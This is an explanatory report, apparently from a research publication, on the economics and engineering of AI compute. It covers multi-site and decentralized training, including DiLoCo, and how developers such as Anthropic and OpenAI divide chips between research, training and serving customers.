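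To finish training in 100 days, the 1.7-trillion-parameter model that suits 100,000 H100s needs an update about every 13 seconds. If its developer divided the chips between two sites, each site would send the other 3.4 terabytes per update. That takes 27 seconds at 1 terabit per second, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. At 10 terabits per second it takes 2.7 seconds, which would lengthen the run by about a fifth if the chips did nothing during the transfer. In practice, they can send the corrections for some layers while they calculate those for others. Even without this overlap, a link of 42 terabits per second would keep the delay to 5%. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, or about 51 terabits per second in total, so a single pair would be enough.

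A signal also needs about 5 microseconds for each kilometre of fibre. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,130 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire. A signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to get from one to the other, which hardly matters once every 13 seconds but matters a great deal if the chips have to wait for it in every layer. The table compares the ways of splitting the 1.7-trillion-parameter model between two such sites. It assumes 60 layers, 52 million tokens per update and 10,000 two-byte numbers per token:

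| Split by | Traffic each way per update | When the chips need it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3.4 TB | Once per update |
| Layers | 1 TB | Continuously, piece by piece |
| Matrices or experts | Over 100 TB | In every layer |

Splitting matrices or experts between sites is too slow to be practical. Each piece of text would need at least 120 crossings, 60 in the forward pass and 60 in the backward pass, which would take 0.7 seconds in total. With 64 pieces per update, the waiting alone could take 43 seconds. Developers therefore keep both kinds of splitting within a single site.

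The choice between splitting the data and splitting the layers is closer. *PowerScale* (2026) argues that sites should split the data because splitting the model requires constant, fast communication. In this example, splitting the layers needs less bandwidth. But low-communication training depends on each site being able to train alone for a while, as a site with a full copy of the model can do even when the link fails. A site with only half of the layers has to stop.

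One simulation suggests that distance can greatly slow training even when sites split only the data. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 8,192 H100s at two sites. At 1,000 kilometres, training took about 26 times as long as at 300 metres. Hollow-core fibre, in which signals travel about 50% faster, reduced this to 17 times. The researchers work for Corning, a fibre manufacturer, and recommend keeping sites 10–100 kilometres apart.

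The simulation's result depends on how its sites communicate. They exchange corrections layer by layer, so the delay recurs many times in each update. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller test brought an improvement of less than 1%. Each update takes much longer for a frontier model, and its developer could combine the corrections into fewer messages. The simulation is a good reason not to run standard training software unchanged over a long link, but it doesn't establish a general limit on distance.

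### What Microsoft and Google do

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some new and some repurposed, to connect its Fairwater sites with each other and eventually with other sites. Microsoft chose distant locations because of land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that training a model now takes the infrastructure of several data centres.

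*PowerScale* states that Microsoft splits the model between sites. But Microsoft describes each GPU as processing a slice of the training text and then sharing its results with all the others, which fits splitting the data rather than the model.

It is unclear how often the sites work together on one model. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the network also lets the company place different kinds of work, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, wherever there is room. This arrangement needs far less bandwidth than a synchronous run. Neither of Microsoft's accounts names a model trained across both sites or gives the speed of the link.

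Google has more of a track record in multi-site training, though apparently over shorter distances. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres. For Gemini 2.5, Google split the data between buildings, and Epoch AI suspects that it used two to four buildings close together. In the longest-distance test that Epoch AI mentions, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. SpaceXAI reportedly had trouble linking Colossus 1 even to its nearby sister sites.

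### Epoch AI's 10 GW training run

Epoch AI also examined whether a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over many sites. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and considered a hypothetical network with a data centre beside each plant, linked by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation, they could deliver 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

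The example model is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumes that each update uses 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million updates, each of which can last 4.8 seconds. The corrections for each update come to 144 terabytes. A link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, carries them in 190 milliseconds, and the length of the ring adds 24 milliseconds. Together these delays are less than 5% of the time for an update, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

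Such a network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million to lay fibre and the rest for switches. Building the data centres would cost around $90 billion, excluding chips.

The least certain number is the 1.1 billion tokens per update, because DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. The formula for the critical batch size in the previous section gives about 360 million for this much text. At that size, each update could last only 1.5 seconds, and the exchange would lengthen the run by up to 14%. The developer could reduce this delay by doing some of the exchange during computation or by paying for more fibre, which is cheap at this scale, so Epoch AI's conclusion still holds.

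Hardware failures look like a bigger problem than the distance between sites. Epoch AI assumes that developers have already solved the problems of coordinating chips within each site. But if 100,000 GPUs have a failure every 18 minutes, as Salpekar and colleagues expect, 3.7 million would have one about every 30 seconds at the same rate. A fully synchronous run would make very little progress between failures.

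Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, and to spread out when they need more than 10 GW. A single campus can use any training method, including ones that need a lot of communication, and it needs many fewer permits than a network that crosses state borders. The main reason to use several sites is that utilities are more willing to supply them. Requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and a utility that builds for a huge customer may be left with the cost if that customer goes bankrupt. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that existing American grids could supply another 76 GW of data centres if those data centres cut their demand for 22 hours a year.

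### Low-communication training

Sites can exchange far less if each of them trains alone for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), from Google DeepMind, which works in rounds:

1. All sites start with the same parameters. Each trains on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, which can be as many as 500.
2. Each site compares its new parameters with the old ones to find its overall change.
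3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. They apply the average to the shared model with momentum, which means that they also move it some way further in the direction of earlier rounds.
5. Every site takes over the new shared model and starts the next round.

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that eight groups of chips trained this way produced as good a model as synchronous training, with 500 times less communication. For the 1.7-trillion-parameter model, a round of 500 steps lasts 1.8 hours. The two sites would need about 4 gigabits per second on average, compared with 2 terabits per second if they exchanged data at every update.

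The average is misleading, however, because DiLoCo sends everything at the end of each round while the chips wait. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. It also uses only 4 bits for each number it sends.

Both versions still require all sites to stay synchronised. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removed that requirement. Each group of chips sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary CPUs. The program waits for at least one group, then briefly for others, merges the fragments it has received and sends back the result. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others continue without it, and the failed group catches up when it returns.

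In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each interrupted about once a year, eight loosely coupled groups of chips did useful work 80% of the time. With conventional training, the figure was 18%, or 40% if training could drop the broken chips and continue with the rest. This is probably the strongest argument for loose coupling at the scale Epoch AI considers, and it would apply even if all the chips were on one campus.

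The method also makes it easier to combine sites of different ages. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, and speeds also varied randomly. The model was as good as one trained with every group waiting for the slowest. Without the short extra waiting time, its average score on text benchmarks fell from 55.3% to 51.4%.

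*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over real long-distance links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional methods. At two bytes per parameter, a full exchange of the model takes 38 to 96 seconds. Sending a twenty-fourth of it at each step, as in Google's other experiments, takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, and the chips can work on the next steps during the transfer.

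Developers can send less data between sites by using even fewer bits per number, but it is uncertain how few are enough. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over 1,000 kilometres of fibre with a network of only 22,000 parameters and found that 5 bits per number were enough, which lets a link carry three times as many updates as 16 bits. For a small language model, 1 bit was enough early in training, but nobody knows whether it would be near the end. Some bits must arrive intact however few are sent. Each block of 32 numbers shared a scale factor, and an error rate of one in a million in those factors ruined the language model's run.

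### How much quality is lost

Copies of a model at different sites diverge while they train separately, and training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to calculate that going from one site to eight is like cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend held up to 10,000 sites, the factor would be six.

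The same trend implies that training across two sites takes about 1.15 times as much compute to reach the same result, so two equal sites would provide about 1.75 times the effective compute of one. For 40 sites the factor is about 2. A developer that replaced a gigawatt campus with 40 loosely linked sites of 25 MW would therefore get about as much effective compute as a single 500 MW campus provides.

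Google's newer results look better. Its largest comparison used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The average text score was 69.8% with eight groups and 70.1% with synchronous training, and the image scores were 58.8% and 58.7%. But the synchronous model's text score changed by 0.4 points when the researchers simulated hardware failures, so these benchmarks may be too coarse to detect a moderate loss of quality.

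Two of the other large experiments used the internet. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe a run by Prime Intellect, a company that develops tools for training on scattered hardware. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such run so far:

| | INTELLECT-1 | Google's 5B test | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 5 billion | 72 billion |
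| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Participants at a time | Up to 14 servers on three continents | 8 groups of chips | About 17 contributors |
| Communication saved | 400-fold | About 240-fold (simulated) | 146-fold per exchange, with one exchange every 30 steps |
| Quality | Similar to a centrally trained model with similar compute | Within 0.3 points of synchronous training | Close to Llama 2 70B |

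Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models learned from different text, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does show that the method can produce a competent model of this size. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

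### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, which needs no connection between copies of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect took advantage of this to train the 32-billion-parameter model of the same name. Contributors around the world ran the model on mathematics and programming tasks and sent in its attempts, while one trusted cluster did all the training.

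The attempts are only text, so the 4,096 used in each step come to perhaps 160 megabytes at 10,000 tokens each. The new parameters come to 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach the contributors. Contributors didn't have to wait for them, because the trainer accepted attempts from a model two steps out of date. In one experiment, enough checked attempts for the next step were ready 22 minutes after the new parameters had gone out. The training step also took about 22 minutes, so the central chips were rarely idle.

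Inference used about four times as much compute as training, so only a fifth of the compute had to be in one place. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to shrink as tasks get harder, because a model then needs more attempts for each success it can learn from.

Strangers who contribute work could cheat to save money by running a smaller model or choosing easy tasks. The software therefore assigned the tasks and required contributors to submit a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results with every attempt. A checker can verify the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated the text because it can process the whole attempt at once.

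INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that training across several sites is workable than that the training improved the model. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. The model had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

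A frontier developer can easily send a model's parameters between sites. A trillion parameters at one byte each take eight seconds to send at 1 terabit per second, and 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The 20–30 MW sites that Anthropic and OpenAI have been seeking are therefore more useful than their size suggests, because they can generate attempts for a model that trains elsewhere.

### Scattered machines on the internet

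According to *Agora* (2026), conventional large-scale training relies on three conditions: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and a stable stock of hardware under one owner. A company training across several campuses only partly meets the network condition, and a project that accepts contributors over the internet meets none of the three.

Covenant-72B was trained by contributors at different sites, whom a blockchain system paid for useful work. Anyone could join, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would exclude most hobbyists. To judge a contribution, a validator applied it to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. On average, 24 contributors were active at a time, and the system used the work of 17.

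Every contributor trained alone for 20 minutes and then sent only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which cut the data sent 146-fold compared with sending every change as a 32-bit number. Contributors kept the unsent changes and added them to later rounds. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips worked about 94.5% of the time. The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the download limit of 500 megabits per second that they also report, because one contribution is about 2 gigabytes and fetching 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes.

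The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. This is a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and 100,000 H100s could do that much computation in little more than three hours.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because such projects will struggle to gather enough chips, which it considers a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A run of that size, which is the scale of GPT-4, would be a concern for any regulation that relies on finding large data centres.

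If the 20-fold growth continued from Covenant-72B, training runs over the internet would reach GPT-4's compute about 15 months later, around the middle of 2027. Finishing such a run in the time Covenant-72B took would require the equivalent of about 6,000 B200s, compared with roughly 136 for Covenant-72B.

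## Dividing capacity between research, training and serving users

A developer has to decide every week how many of its chips run experiments, how many train the next model and how many serve paying customers. Serving customers brings in money at once, while research and training pay off months later or not at all. The available figures suggest that developers spend half or more of their compute budget on research and development (R&D). Only a tenth to a quarter of that R&D share goes into the final training runs of models they release.

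### How developers divide their budgets

Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which Epoch AI's estimate of $9 billion for R&D is about half. Accounts made public through the journalist Ed Zitron are consistent with these figures. Cape Fear Advisors puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

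Epoch AI has also broken down spending at Anthropic and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI relied on press reports of $4.1 billion in training costs and $4.5 billion in revenue at a 40% gross margin. That margin implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The reports drew on projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates somewhat speculative.

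Anthropic's S-1 provides firmer evidence for 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion and estimates that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Kahn reports that serving cost $2.4 billion, which would be 27% of that bill.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D share |
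|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About $8 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | Up to 73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

A company can have a high R&D share because it has few customers. Z.ai's revenue in those six months was only $27 million, while OpenAI serves around a billion people. Anthropic's R&D share, however, seems to have risen while its sales were growing rapidly, though the size of the rise is uncertain because the two Anthropic rows come from different kinds of source. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in R&D, but that is more than the whole compute bill and probably includes other research costs such as salaries.

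### How little goes into final training runs

When people talk about the cost of training a model, they usually mean the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs, including post-training, with the rest of developers' spending on R&D compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final runs. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai.

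For the Chinese companies, the R&D totals come from the published accounts. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run from its compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour, which puts the cost of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from these ranges. Because market conditions affect all models alike, they used the same utilisation and price for every model in each repetition, so errors in these two inputs don't cancel out. To allow for the delay between research and release, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

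The Chinese figures are weaker than they look, for several reasons. MiniMax's largest item is a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%, with a range from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for the utilisation they assumed for reinforcement learning, 5–20% and 1–10%. Their $141 million total is supposed to cover the year to September 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for just the last nine months of that period. If the nine-month figure is right, the true total for the year is higher and the share for final runs is lower.

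The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between tests. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the FLOP. These problems make the ranking of the three companies unreliable, though final runs are probably still the smaller part of R&D.

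### Why experiments use so much compute

A new model design or training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so researchers test many ideas on small models and repeat the promising ones at larger sizes. A thousand tests that each use a thousandth of the final run's compute, or ten that each use a tenth, together use as much compute as the final run.

OpenAI's figures imply that it spent about 9.4 times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. A careful research team could easily spend that much. It might run 2,000 tests at a thousandth of the final size, 200 at a hundredth and 30 at a tenth, which together cost as much as seven final runs. One full-size model that turns out too weak to release brings the total to eight. The remaining money, enough for 1.4 final runs, would have to pay for basic research and for generating synthetic training data.

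AI systems that do research themselves may push this up further. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's amended S-1 that the company may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A model that writes code or plans experiments for the company's researchers is doing inference, so it competes directly with models that answer customers for the same kind of chips.

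### What a follower saves

A company that knew in advance which ideas would work could skip most of the experiments. At OpenAI's ratio, it could produce the same models with as little as about a tenth of the R&D spending. In practice, a follower would save less, because it has to adapt the methods to its own chips and data and learns only part of what the leader knows. Some of that knowledge spreads through papers and rumours. A follower can also train on the output of leading models, or learn from a competitor's product that something is possible.

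If followers save a lot this way, final training runs should make up a larger share of their R&D spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, since its R&D compute cost 4.4 times as much as its final runs, compared with 10.4 times at OpenAI. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's ratio of 8.1 is much closer to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

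The ratio may be the wrong measure, because a follower could spend what it saves on more experiments. Its ratio would then look like the leader's even though it was catching up quickly. A better test would be to compare what two companies spent to reach the same level of ability, but most developers don't publish the accounts needed for this.

### Why Anthropic didn't move more chips to customers

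Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving. That is a margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. With a margin that high, it seems strange that a company short of capacity would use only about a quarter of its compute to serve customers.

Part of the answer is that $6.80 is an average. A subscriber who reaches a usage limit has already paid for the month, so further use brings in no extra revenue unless it prevents a cancellation. Businesses that pay by use would pay more if they could use more, so limiting them costs Anthropic revenue.

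Models also go out of date quickly. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* (许) summarises a discussion in which Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released after April. Some customers would have spent the same money on older models, so not all of that revenue is due to research. But a developer that switched its research chips to serving customers for half a year would soon be selling an outdated product, probably at a much lower price.

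Anthropic could also serve far more paid work without a matching increase in spending. By Kahn's figures, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving rose only 2.35-fold, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year, and attributes the rise to newer hardware, better software and more capable models. Anthropic's move towards charging by use probably contributed too, since heavy users on a flat fee are expensive to serve.

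### The shortage of 2026

Despite these gains, Anthropic's customers faced a shortage of computing capacity in the first months of 2026, after demand had grown much faster than the company had planned for. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes paying customers facing usage limits and outages. Anthropic tightened the limits further at peak hours, when spare chips are least likely to be available. OpenAI, which had bought more capacity, responded by saying it would double its own limits.

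The limits eased in May, when Anthropic leased Colossus 1, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts within a month. In Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company announced three changes on the same day:

- It doubled the amount that subscribers on most paid plans could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period.
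- It ended the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers.
- It let developers who build on its Opus models send considerably more requests.

Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* connects the changes with complaints about aggressive caps and with the shift to usage-based pricing.

The timing is good evidence that capacity had been the reason for the limits, but the size of the increase is harder to interpret. If each GPU at Colossus 1 counts as one H100, the site added about 18% to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If about 27% of Anthropic's fleet had been serving customers and all the new chips were used for that too, serving capacity would have grown by nearly 70%. Anthropic could still double the limits because most users don't reach them. It also applied the new limits at once, possibly before it had all the chips, and credited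 its other recent compute deals as well.

Relief was expensive. The table combines revenue from Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and from Rijo with compute spending from Downing, from Forlini and from Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
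| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $1.70 |

Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145% in the second quarter, while its compute spending rose by only 70%. In the third quarter, compute spending grew faster than revenue, and the expensive short-term compute made up about half of it. Anthropic gives the short-term compute as a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, along with $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the operating margin without such charges and stock-based pay fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute.

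### Whether a shortage delays new models

A chip shortage can delay a model's release by leaving the developer with too few chips to finish training the model or to serve it once it is trained. A competitor's claim that this has happened is weak evidence by itself, because competitors can't see how the developer divides its chips and they gain if customers doubt that it can deliver.

The figures for Anthropic don't support a general delay. The company used most of its compute for R&D during at least the first half of 2026, so it could have found chips for a new model by postponing experiments. And if Nanos is right about the third quarter, new models reached customers during 2026 and quickly became the main source of revenue. One particularly large model could still have been delayed, but that would have been because the company chose to use its chips for something else.

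Instead of waiting for more chips before releasing a large model, developers can charge a high price for it, limit how much each customer uses it or offer it to a small group first. The best sign that a shortage of chips had delayed a release would be a finished model that stayed unreleased until new chips arrived and then came out unchanged. Even then, an outsider would have to rule out safety testing as the reason, because it can happen during the same weeks.

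### Moving chips between serving and reinforcement learning

A serving fleet's spare chips can do a lot of other work at night. If a developer has 300,000 H100-equivalents for serving, about a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and average demand is three quarters of peak demand, then 75,000 H100-equivalents are free on average. Running at 10% of their peak 8-bit throughput, they could do 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of extra work in 100 days, about a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4's entire training.

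Reinforcement learning is well suited to these gaps because most of it is inference. When demand falls, the developer can switch a group of chips over as follows:

1. It stops sending new requests to that group and lets the current ones finish.
2. It loads the latest parameters of the model in training. A trillion parameters at one byte each come to about 14 gigabytes per chip in a 72-chip rack, which takes only seconds over a fast network.
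3. The chips generate attempts at training tasks and send them to the cluster that does the training.
4. When customers return, the developer saves the unfinished attempts as text and reloads the product model.

Little work is lost, since the model can reread a saved attempt and continue. The training cluster does have to cope with a supply of attempts that rises and falls during the day. Other kinds of work move less easily:

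| Work | How easily it can give up chips |
|---|---|
| Serving users live | Hardly at all, because users are waiting |
| Requests that customers allow to wait for hours | Easily |
| Attempts for reinforcement learning | Within minutes |
| Small experiments | Easily, from the last checkpoint |
| Large pre-training run | Only by dropping a whole copy of the model or stopping the run |

A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. It is unclear which kind of training the source meant, but reinforcement learning and small experiments would be the natural choices.

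Using different kinds of chips complicates such transfers, because software tuned for one kind doesn't run well on another without extra work. Forlini describes a system that Anthropic built to place each job on a suitable chip and cloud, which the company says took years of significant investment. A smaller developer with one kind of chip doesn't need such a system, but it has fewer alternatives when that chip is scarce.

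### What contracts and cloud hosting prevent

Contracts usually give a developer a reason to keep its chips busy. Anthropic, for example, owes much of its committed spending even if its customers use little, so leaving chips idle for an hour saves it almost nothing. This makes even a mediocre experiment worth running at night, when customer demand is lower.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute but also compete with it, and Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. If a cloud provider hosts a developer's model and sells access to its own customers, the provider may also control the chips, in which case the developer can't count on using them for research when those customers are asleep.

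Banks, hospitals and governments often need their data to stay in a particular region, and Anthropic is adding inference capacity in Europe and Asia partly for them. Spare chips in Texas can't relieve a European peak if the requests aren't allowed to leave Europe. Spare chips in Europe are easier to use. They can run reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics tasks overnight, because that training needs no customer data.

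The length of a computing contract affects which work a developer should run under it. Anthropic would be unwise to start a six-month synchronous training run on SpaceX's chips, which it could lose on 90 days' notice. Serving users and generating attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning carry less risk there, because a developer can move this work to another site one copy of the model at a time.

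### How serving costs influence which models customers get

Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a larger model directly reduces the number of tokens that a fleet can serve. The next table takes the same 300,000 H100-equivalents at 10% utilisation and assumes that customers want 10 trillion tokens a day:

| Active parameters | Most tokens the fleet can serve per day | Share of the fleet needed |
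|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 51 trillion | 19% |
| 100 billion | 26 trillion | 39% |
| 200 billion | 13 trillion | 78% |
| 400 billion | 6.4 trillion | 156% |

The real numbers depend heavily on utilisation, which is higher when a model reads a long prompt than when it writes an answer. The table also uses the average over a day, so the developer would already run short of capacity for the 200-billion-parameter model at peak hours. It could price the largest model high enough to drive away much of the demand, as OpenAI in effect did with GPT-4.5, or use that model to train a smaller one and sell the smaller one instead.

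Chip rents set a minimum price for tokens. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour and runs the 200-billion-parameter model at 10% utilisation produces about 1.8 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $1.35 per million. With an 85% margin, the price would be about $9 per million. If the developer has to rent extra chips at twice the usual rate, the additional tokens cost $2.70 per million, which is still far below the price. Expensive short-term compute can therefore be worth renting to serve customers who pay by use, even when it would not be worth renting for experiments.

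A margin of 85% also leaves room for competitors to push prices down. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. If all its prices fell by half and usage stayed the same, the margin on serving would still be 70%, but Anthropic would have less to spend on research, because the money left over from serving pays for experiments and training runs.

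Older models also take up capacity, because some customers haven't switched to newer ones. These are often large companies that need time to test a replacement. Each model needs its own copies in memory, and those copies run efficiently only when enough people use them at once. A developer short of chips therefore has a reason to withdraw old models early, even if some customers would prefer to keep them.

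## Reusing capacity built for another purpose

The previous use of a site mostly determines how much of it a new user can keep. A developer can switch a training cluster to serving customers within weeks, with almost no new equipment. Converting a bitcoin mine into an AI data centre takes about a year or longer, and the developer can reuse little except the land and the power supply.

### What carries over

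The grid connection is usually the most valuable part to reuse, because a new one takes 2.5 to 5 years and the electricity can run any kind of machine. The terms of the connection may not suit the new use, though. Bitcoin miners often accept cheaper power that the utility can cut at peak hours. A training run with good checkpoints can tolerate these cuts, but a service with customers waiting can't. A utility that agreed to supply a steady load may also object to the power swings of a large training run.

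The land and outer walls can also be reused. Most of the cooling and wiring inside can't, because it can't support racks as dense as the NVL72. An NVL72 rack also weighs about 1.4 tonnes, which can be too much for an older floor. An owner that wants to keep an air-cooled building can spread the GPUs over more racks, as Meta did, but this requires custom racks and cabling.

A training cluster has more than enough network capacity for inference. But a site designed for inference may have fast links inside each rack and only modest ones between racks, so its owner may have to add switches and fibre before training a large model there.

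GPUs and TPUs can do either kind of work, while chips designed for a single task often can't. The last obstacle is software. A developer that runs its models on Nvidia chips can move to another Nvidia site quickly, but one that has only used TPUs has to rewrite and retune a lot of code, which can take months.

The time saved by reusing a site tends to be worth more than the savings on construction. Under Epoch AI's cost assumptions, the building, land and utility works make up less than a third of the price of a data centre. For 100,000 H100s, they would cost about $1.7 billion at the density of Colossus 1. If a converted site opens two years earlier than a new one would have, renting out the same chips at $2.40 an hour each can bring in about $4.2 billion in that time.

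The table compares the main conversions described below:

| Conversion | Kept | Replaced or added | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory to Colossus 1 | Building shell | Power, cooling, network, chips | 122 days to the first cluster | Not public |
| Colossus 1 from training to serving | All the hardware | Models and software | Weeks | Little beyond the rent |
| Meta's GPUs from recommendations to language models | Chips | Training network, software | Not public | Mainly the network |
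| Ordinary data centre to Meta Prometheus | Site, 319 MW of power | Most of the power, new buildings, chips | About 9 months to the first AI chips | About $38 million per added MW |
| Bitcoin mine to Lake Mariner | Land, grid connection | Buildings, cooling, network, chips | About a year to the first AI chips | $8–10 million per MW, plus chips |
| Alps supercomputer to language models | All the hardware | Software | No construction | About $14 million of chip time for one model |

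### Why SpaceX let Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 to train its Grok models. SpaceX's *S-1/A* puts the time to the first working cluster at 122 days, compared with about two years for a new 100 MW data centre. The comparison flatters the company a little, because xAI started with the shell of an existing factory and went on adding chips long after the 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024, 200,000 the following February and 280,000 by July 2025.

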